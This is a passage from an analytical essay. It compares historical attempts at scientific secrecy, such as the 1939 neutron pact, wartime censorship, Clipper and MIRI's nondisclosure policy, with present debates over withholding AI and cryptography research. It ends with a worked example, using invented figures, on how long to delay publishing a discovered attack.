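Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, focused more on espionage. He estimated that key ideas reached Moscow between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. If AI laboratories can do no better, the leading one will have little time to make its system safe before rivals catch up. He concluded that safety research has to proceed alongside work on making AI more capable.

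Ord himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this well, helped by recruits who believed in communism. Germany learned almost nothing. His range therefore describes one very good intelligence service, and a laboratory facing weaker spies might keep its lead longer. His advice about safety research is still sensible, because a laboratory cannot know in advance how good the spies will be.

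Ord also describes a leak that involved no spying. The first edition of the *Smyth Report* contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and saw what the Americans wanted to hide. An AI company that edits a safety report after publication could reveal what it wants to hide in the same way.

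Ord warns against relying on the atomic bomb as the only guide to AI. He points out that the world is not on the brink of total war, that the new technologies are not weapons, and that companies may do more of the work than governments. He therefore hoped AI would avoid an arms race. That hope looks optimistic now that American officials fear Chinese theft of AI research, but his warning still applies.

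### Why software may be the wrong model

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, both the company and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this reasoning might not suit AI.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares what publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result anyway or cannot use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the result but not to discover it. Defenders gain only if a remedy exists and they can put it in place. A software company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically, so publication after a short delay usually helps defenders more than attackers.

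Many misuses of AI have no such fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Programs that detect machine-made text or speech may help, but attackers can use the same programs to select fakes that go undetected.

In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip's access field, showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing, because owners could not fully fix the problem without giving up master keys. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 are more like those locks than like ordinary software flaws, because a replacement exists but will take years to install everywhere.

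Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary and restrict it to deliberate misuse. They leave out other benefits of openness, including outsiders' ability to hold laboratories to account, so a result that fails their test might still be worth publishing. They also tell researchers to ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good rule for a field that can agree, but in 1939 it would have kept the physicists at Columbia silent while the group in Paris published.

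### Seven attempts at secrecy

The table compares the main episodes. "Outside review" means scrutiny by people who did not belong to the group keeping the secret.

| Episode | Adversary | Kind of secret | Who decided | Legal force | Outside review | End date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 pact | Germany | Neutrons per fission | Each laboratory | None | Cooperating laboratories | When publication became safe | Paris published and the pact collapsed |
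| 1940 censorship | Germany | Uranium measurements and ideas | Breit's committee of scientists | None | Limited circulation | End of the war, in practice 1946 | Most papers stayed secret; effect on Germany disputed |
| 1946 act | Any foreign country | Weapons, materials and reactor data | Atomic Energy Commission | Criminal penalties | People with clearance | None | Soviet test in 1949; definition of Restricted Data still in force |
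| 1981 review scheme | Foreign governments | Cryptography papers | The author, after NSA advice | None | Appeal committee | None | Few objections; faded after about a decade |
| Clipper, 1993 | Criminals and foreign governments | Cipher design | NSA | Classification | Five invited experts | None | Few buyers; cipher released in 1998 |
| MIRI, 2018 | Anyone who might build dangerous AI | Research ideas | MIRI | None | None by default | None | Programme largely failed by 2020; most results still private |
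| December 2026 | Foreign governments and criminals | Mathematical attacks | Companies, with government advice | None announced | Government agencies | None | Too early to judge |

The censorship of 1940 is the only case that combined the advantages of a single enemy, a committee of fellow experts and an ending that everyone could recognise. It kept the results secret and returned the papers to their authors, but German failings make it hard to say how much the secrecy achieved.

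### Without courts or archives

A government can vet people before they see a secret, prosecute those who reveal it and eventually declassify it. A private group can dismiss an employee who talks, and a company can sue over a stolen trade secret, but neither has a security service or a public archive.

Defenders of private secrecy can answer that governments used these powers badly. Groves relied on Britain's vetting of Fuchs, the injunction against *The Progressive* made the article famous, and the Venona telegrams stayed secret until 1995. A private group can also release a result right away, without approval from Congress.

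Historians could eventually read Tolman's reports on declassification and the German Army's review of graphite because governments had kept the papers. An AI company that closes may delete its notes, and outsiders may never learn that they existed. Nate Soares wrote that MIRI could share its findings later, but did not promise that it would. Private groups therefore have more need than governments did to record what they withhold and to let someone independent see the record.

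### When the danger comes from the developers

The physicists of 1940 feared what Germany would do with their results, while many AI safety researchers fear that a well-meaning company will lose control of its own system. Secrecy about that danger can keep evidence from the people who might stop the company.

The atomic scientists also faced a danger from their own work. In 1942 Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. His colleagues did more calculations and convinced themselves and him that this could not happen. Ord credits them with taking the idea seriously, but notes that wartime secrecy ruled out any external review. The calculation got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper, even though everyone's life might depend on it and the people who made it wanted the bomb to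 work.

The wartime physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 Los Alamos physicists made a serious error in predicting the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. They expected 5 megatons and got about three times as much, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute nothing. Ord thinks the wartime team needed to keep the chance of a major error below 1 per cent and doubts that it did. The two calculations were different, so we can't infer the chance of an error in the first from the mistake in the second, but Castle Bravo shows that the best experts available could miss something important.

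This part of the atomic history therefore applies very well to AI, as an argument against developers keeping their own mistakes secret. Ord suggests two partial remedies that require no publication. One group could try to build the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate team could work through the problem from scratch. METR's access to Anthropic's private report serves a similar purpose, although a company can choose how much its reviewers see.

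Secrecy about progress may also frighten rivals into dangerous work. By 1943 American physicists knew so little about German reactors that they feared Germany would poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material. Some began studying how to make such a weapon, and stopped when further analysis made a German attack look unlikely. But Ord also argues that if the Germans had known in 1942 how seriously the Americans were working on a bomb, they would very likely have expanded their own project. Whether hiding a laboratory's progress slows a race depends on whether rivals would otherwise learn that it is ahead or behind.

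The older reasoning for withholding results fits attacks on cryptography better. Most people who would use such an attack to steal secrets are outside the companies, so withholding it does not protect its discoverers from criticism in the same way.

### Secret numbers and secret ideas

Fermi knew what his carbon measurement was for, and another physicist could check it by repeating the experiment. MIRI withheld ideas whose uses it could not foresee. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also means a group may spend years keeping useless or wrong ideas secret.

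But the physicists had good reason to withhold some untested ideas, such as Louis Turner's proposal for what became the plutonium bomb. A good idea can also be harder to rediscover than a number. In July 1939 Szilard realised that a reactor would work better if the uranium were spaced through the moderator in lumps rather than mixed in evenly. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures, calculated in 1940 that these would need enriched uranium, and set reactors aside. In 1943 spies told them that the British and Americans were using natural uranium. They then found the better arrangement almost immediately.

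The idea would probably have stayed secret for less than three years in peacetime, because the German invasion had interrupted Soviet research. Still, it stayed secret for as long as nobody in Moscow knew that natural uranium would work. A group with a sound idea may gain a lot by hiding both the idea and the fact that it worked.

Alignment researchers have difficulty knowing whether an idea is sound. Szilard could judge Turner's letter because he knew what a bomb needed, and Breit's committee had several experts who could do the same. Researchers who are still trying to define the alignment problem have no comparable test, and they need outside criticism more. The physicists' experience is therefore a weak argument for withholding early alignment research by default, but it supports withholding a specific method once competent people agree that it would speed up the development of dangerous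 systems.

Malo Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Such an agreement would bind the large laboratories, which MIRI could not do by keeping its own research secret.

### Model weights

Fuchs gave Moscow a description of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors like those at Hanford to make the plutonium. Someone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the finished product without paying for the training. Shevlane and Dafoe note that published weights are especially useful to people who understand the research but lack the money to train a model themselves.

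A thief would still need powerful computers to run the model, and newer models would soon overtake it. One large file may also be easier to guard than ideas in thousands of people's heads, because copying it can take longer. Fuchs could describe implosion in an afternoon, whereas copying a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days if the company let only one megabyte a second leave its network (the file size and speed limit are invented).

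There are good reasons to think that a company can protect a model's weights, but they concern guarding an object, and the history of withheld papers offers little evidence about that. The Franck committee's advice in 1945 to control fissionable material because the ideas would spread is a closer precedent. The comparison is still imperfect, because a thief can copy weights without removing the original, and the company may not notice.

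Weights also create a problem the physicists never had, because a model that has found an attack may be able to find it again for another user. Anthropic and OpenAI said in December that they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. To keep the method secret, the companies have to protect their notes and also control what their models will do for users.

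### How long is a delay worth having?

Secrecy can do harm even while the secret is kept. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting messages about encryption had left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat. An American official felt the need to tell people they did not have to hoard food. An example with invented figures shows how to weigh such harms against the benefit of delay.

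Suppose a company finds an attack on a widely used system. Defenders need 12 months to replace the system, and until then attackers who know the method would do $10 million of damage a month. There is also a 30 per cent chance that the company has made a mistake, perhaps about which other systems are safe, that insiders would miss but outsiders would catch immediately if they saw the work. The mistake would cost $10 million a month, so secrecy costs an average of 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million a month, or $36 million over the year.

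Let *r* be the chance that attackers independently rediscover the method in any given month. The secret then survives *k* months with probability (1 − *r*)*ᵏ*. Compared with immediate publication, a year's secrecy avoids the following damage, in millions of dollars:

10 × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … + (1 − *r*)¹²]

| Chance of rediscovery each month | Damage avoided ($ million) | Cost of unfound errors ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
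|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 112 | 36 | 76 |
| 5% | 87 | 36 | 51 |
| 20% | 37 | 36 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 36 | −26 |

Keeping a result secret for a year stops being worthwhile when the chance that someone else will discover it is a little over 20 per cent a month. The higher of the two 2017 estimates for software flaws is 15 to 20 per cent a year, or less than 2 per cent a month, so at that rate the company should clearly wait. But if unfound errors do three times as much harm, the break-even point falls to about 1.6 per cent a month, or 18 per cent a year, which is within the estimated range, so the estimate no longer settles whether the company should wait.

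The length of the delay also matters. If the chance of rediscovery is 20 per cent a month, five months of secrecy produce a net benefit of about $12 million, compared with $1 million for a full year. By the sixth month, there is only a 26 per cent chance that the result is still secret. Withholding it for that month avoids $2.6 million of damage on average but costs $3 million because errors go unfound. A company that expects quick rediscovery should therefore plan a short delay, even if defenders will need much longer.

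A pact can make secrecy worthwhile by lowering the chance that the secret gets out. Suppose it can get out only if one of five other laboratories finds the method and publishes it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in any month. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent a month, and a year's secrecy loses about $3 million. If four of the five agree to stay silent, the monthly chance falls to 5 per cent and a year's secrecy gains $51 million. For the same reason, Szilard needed nearly every laboratory to join, and Shevlane and Dafoe's rule works much better for a whole field than for one researcher acting alone.

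The example leaves out two things that could matter a great deal. Publication might make defenders move faster, which would favour openness. Attackers also differ in how likely they are to rediscover the method. An intelligence agency with its own advanced AI might find it within months and tell nobody, while ordinary criminals would still need someone to publish it. In that case, a company might do well to withhold the details for longer to keep them from criminals, while warning users to assume that a foreign government already has them.
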